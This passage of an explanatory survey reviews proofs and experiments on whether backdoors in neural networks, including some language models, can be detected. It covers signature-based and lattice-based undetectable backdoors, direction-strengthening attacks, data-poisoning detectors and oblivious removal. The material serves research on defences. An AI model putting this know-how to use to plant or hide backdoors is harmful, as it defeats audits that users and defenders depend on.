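Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so each run produces a different network. Honest training therefore produces networks from a distribution P, and an attacker's training produces them from another distribution Q. A tester receives one network and guesses which distribution it came from. The tester's advantage has the same formula as for activation vectors, except that the tester now examines a whole network.

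P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the networks grow. A tester with unlimited time might still succeed, for instance by trying every possible secret key, but a 200-bit key has about 10⁶⁰ possible values.

A tester with query (black-box) access can only submit inputs and read the answers. A tester with white-box access also has the weights and can compute the activations of any input at hand. If a backdoor is white-box undetectable, no efficient test on the activations of clean pictures can reveal it. This guarantee does not cover the activations of a triggered picture, because the tester does not have one.

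### What queries and weights cannot reveal

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can backdoor any classifier in a way that testers with query access cannot detect. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). The trigger works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. No efficient tester can find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree, so accuracy on clean inputs stays practically the same. Seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

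An inspector who examines the weights may recognise the part of this backdoor that checks signatures, but still cannot efficiently find an input that activates it. A method such as Neural Cleanse therefore could not recover the trigger. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the attack works on image classification, but that checking the signatures adds considerable computation.

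Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that it computes the same function but further training by gradient descent doesn't change it. This would defeat fine-tuning as a defence, although a user who noticed that training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious.

The white-box results cover much simpler networks, with a single hidden layer of fixed random weights. Training adjusts only what comes after that layer. One result is for hidden layers that apply a cosine function, and the other is for ReLU layers, which turn negative values into zero. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A tester who sees the weights, the training data and even those random numbers still cannot tell whether the network has a backdoor.

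The ReLU result relies on the hardness of a problem called sparse PCA. The tester gets a collection of long lists of random numbers and has to decide whether they come from

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

The first is pure noise, while the second varies slightly more along a hidden direction v, most of whose entries are zero. Spectral Signatures also looks for a direction of unusual variation, but here the extra variation is too weak for such methods to find. Trying every possible set of nonzero entries would work but take too long, since there are about 10²³ ways to choose just 10 entries out of 1,000. The evidence that no faster method exists is a link to the planted clique problem, which is to tell whether a random network contains a hidden group of points that are all connected to one another.

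Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, point out that the advantage in this proof tends to zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, which requires it to shrink faster than one over any polynomial. The difference could matter to a defender who receives many models from the same trainer. An advantage of 0.01 is useless for judging a single network, but the defender could combine the evidence from tens of thousands of them.

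The cosine result assumes that it is hard to find short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack exploits the algebraic structure of a special family of lattices. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case that these are secure. CIRG does not discuss backdoors, but the new attack does not appear to undermine the 2022 proof, which assumes hardness for arbitrary lattices.

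An undetectable backdoor may still be of little use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that in the cosine network, anyone can efficiently find changes to an input that work better than the attacker's secret one. The white-box backdoors also use the same secret change for every input, so anyone who sees one triggered input and its original can trigger the backdoor on any other input. A defender who finds such a pair also has far more information than the tester in the theorem.

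### Proofs for deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger kind of undetectability for deep networks, one that holds even against testers with unlimited time. It applies under three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

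A tester's advantage is then at most roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses n = 10,000 numbers into m = 100, this bound is about 0.1.

Their backdoor lets the trainer take any input and find a distant one that the network maps to almost the same output. It does not let the trainer choose the label. If lattice problems are hard, nobody else can find such inputs efficiently. The two inputs have nearly the same activations from the first layer onwards. Since their outputs also nearly match, the theorem does not show how to make an image of a lorry produce the activations of an image of a cat.

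Choudhary and colleagues consider backdoors that produce a chosen label in ordinary pretrained image classifiers. Nobody knows the distribution of trained weights, so for comparison they use a clean network with random noise added to its weights. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored network from this noisy clean one is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The noisy network gives the same answers as the original when the original is confident enough, so they argue that no sound detector should reject the noisy network.

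Eggen and colleagues object that weights with such noise do not arise naturally. If the noise is noticeable, a defender could reject every network that has it. This would break Choudhary and colleagues' rule for sound detectors but would rarely affect an honest publisher. In their experiments, three detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger had an average advantage of 0.12, and the backdoor lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.5 to about 8 points.

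### Directions the network already has

Any network that distinguishes two classes must have directions in its activation space that separate them. The attack by Eggen and colleagues strengthens one of these directions instead of adding an unrelated one. It requires access to the weights and makes the network misclassify triggered pictures from one chosen class as another.

These attacks on trained networks have no proof of undetectability. The 2022 proof assumes independent random weights and a random secret direction. In these attacks, the trained weights follow an unknown distribution, and a defender could estimate the secret direction because it separates two known classes.

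They conjecture that, for suitable settings, no practical test can detect the change from a single set of weights, even if the defender knows the direction and how much the attacker strengthened it. Training also leaves strong directions in the weights, so a planted one could be mistaken for a learned feature. The conjecture covers only defenders who have no clean model to compare with and cannot train one. A platform that hosts many models of the same design has a better chance of detecting the change.

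The experiments tested a ResNet18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair, the attack's success rate ranged from 85% to 100%. Clean accuracy hardly changed for most of the transformers, but it fell by 3 to 9 points in six of the eight ResNet18 tests.

Unmodified networks also misclassified many of the triggered pictures, so much of the attack's success came from the general fragility of image classifiers. In nine of the 16 combinations, the trigger worked on the clean network more than half the time. The backdoor's contribution varied widely. With the trigger, the CIFAR-10 transformer classified cars as trucks 91% of the time without the backdoor and 95% with it. For one pair of blood cell types, the backdoor raised the success rate from 0% to 89%.

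Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 cases. Pruning, limiting the size of the weights and adding noise to them left the attack with a success rate of at least 35% when each defence was stopped before it reduced clean accuracy by more than 5%. None of these defences compares the activations of triggered pictures with those of real pictures of the target class. The trigger moves a picture's activations along a natural direction, but they could still lie unusually far along it or differ in other directions.

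### When a trigger is just another feature

These proofs all concern a finished model. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) instead considers defenders who filter training data. It argues that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger cannot be distinguished from a natural feature, so detecting it is not a well-defined task.

To support this, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on this data tended to classify pictures containing hats as cats. The altered pictures showed cats in hats and were correctly labelled, so it is unclear why a detector should flag them. In another example, networks trained on unaltered ImageNet often label a picture of something else "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is added to it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*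 (2022) likewise reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

The argument shows that every detector relies on some assumption that an attacker can try to violate, but not that detection fails in practice. Some detectors assume latent separability. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned samples do not help the network classify clean ones.

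Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They treat any yes-or-no property of a picture as a feature, and define its strength as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

where g(k) measures how well a network handles pictures with the feature after training on exactly k examples of it. If ten examples gave a score of 30 and eleven gave 34, the strength at ten would be 4. An effective backdoor has to be strong at some point, because the trigger does nothing without poisoned samples and works well with all of them. If some natural feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one.

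They prove that, under this assumption and if a linear formula predicts well enough how each training picture affects the network, the poisoned samples are the exact solution of an optimisation problem. That problem is too hard to solve exactly, so their detector uses an approximate search. The detector also needs a lot of computation, since they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10.

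Removing the most suspicious 10% of the data (20% in one case) and retraining left accuracy on triggered pictures within one percentage point of accuracy on clean ones in all eight tests. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Activation Clustering and SPECTRE did little against most of these attacks, though SPECTRE had done much better in Qi and colleagues' tests.

The assumption failed at first in one of the eight settings. The data contained so much poison that networks trained on half of it had already learned the trigger fully, so further poisoned samples made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem. The assumption might also fail for a deliberately weak backdoor, which could still be harmful. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test their detector on Qi and colleagues' attacks, which were designed to evade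 detection even if they succeeded less often.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method builds on an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 10 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 3 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 4, and asks the program for 3 + 4 = 7, 5 − 4 = 1 and then 7 + 1 = 8. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. This works even if the program is wrong on 3 + 5, because the user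 never has to ask for that sum directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods can remove backdoors from a model using only queries. They assume only that the model is accurate on average, which a defender can check, and that the true labels have certain structure. One method produces an entire clean model when the labels nearly follow a simple rule, such as a shallow decision tree. Others correct the answer for one input at a time when the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function.

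For linear functions, the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables n, and the defender needs no labelled data. However, the guarantee allows an error up to 20n times that of the original model. These theorems also require a known distribution of inputs. Recognising a cat in a photograph is not known to fit any of the types of function they cover. The results therefore show that a backdoor can be removed without being detected, but they do not provide a method for image classifiers.

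### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who screens inputs while the model is in use. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x* and may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
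4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must decide which.

The attacker's method has to work for a trigger picked at random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and no defender could tell which was which.

For defenders with unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign labels in every possible combination. The best achievable probability of winning is

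max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Detection is therefore reliable if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from random samples of the suspect function's answers, lets these new functions vote on the input, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. This works because a change that affects so few inputs rarely appears in the samples. Large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions, so the theorem helps only against backdoors that affect an extremely small share of inputs.

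An efficient defender can detect backdoors whenever the class is efficiently learnable, and detection is sometimes easier than learning. This is true of decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, when all inputs are equally likely. Like an activation detector, the defender examines how the model reaches its answer, in this case by counting the questions the tree asks. Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible end points and the backdoor changes at most one answer in 2⁴⁰. The trigger must then lead to an end point at least 20 questions deep in either the original or the backdoored tree. A random input has at most a 1,000/2²⁰ chance, or about 0.1%, of getting that deep in the original tree, so a long path is good evidence of a backdoor.

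Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence of this kind exists for polynomial-size circuits, which can express essentially any efficient computation. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Such obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs that do the same thing. The defender has the circuit and the triggered input, so they can compute every intermediate value. If the assumptions hold, no efficient test on a model's internal activity can detect every possible backdoor, even when the trigger is present. The theorem concerns functions that an attacker writes directly, and does not show that ordinary training would ever produce an undetectable backdoor.

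### Why the proofs do not settle data poisoning

The claims of undetectability all give the attacker powers that a data poisoner lacks.

| Work | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | The model | Queries | Proved for any classifier |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Randomness in training | Weights and training data | Proved for one random hidden layer |
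| Bogdanov and colleagues | Randomness in the first layer | Weights | Proved under three conditions |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights | Weights | Proved against a noisy reference |
| Eggen and colleagues | Weights | Weights, but no clean model | Conjectured |
| Christiano and colleagues | The whole function | The function and a possible trigger | Proved for general circuits |

A poisoner chooses neither the random numbers nor the weights, and the victim has the poisoned samples to examine.

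Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that poisoned labels cannot plant a backdoor if the secret rule for which inputs count as triggered is too hard to learn from examples. The result applies when the rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned data. If the victim's training plants the backdoor, that training is itself an efficient way to learn the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could therefore run the same training and recover the rule.

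Kaneko tested this on four language models with two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on a single secret position, and the other on all 16 numbers through secret weights. With 10,000 triggered examples, the models learned the simpler rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the harder rule, neither the models nor the defender did better than guessing.

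The theorem concerns reconstructing the rule and assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs. Getting these examples may be the hardest part. In another experiment, the defender obtained them by applying a trigger reconstruction method to the backdoored model. This worked with moderate extra effort when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, but mostly failed with ten.

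Kaneko's theorem also requires the training examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is later tested, and it excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised against the rule. It therefore does not cover Qi and colleagues' attacks, which use weaker triggers in training than at test time, or Sleeper Agent, which keeps its trigger out of the training data.

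In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably be detectable, citing the success of the Spectral Signatures detector. Qi and colleagues' attacks have since largely evaded that detector, though a difference in the activations remained. None of these theorems establishes whether poisoned data alone can hide a backdoor from every efficient test.
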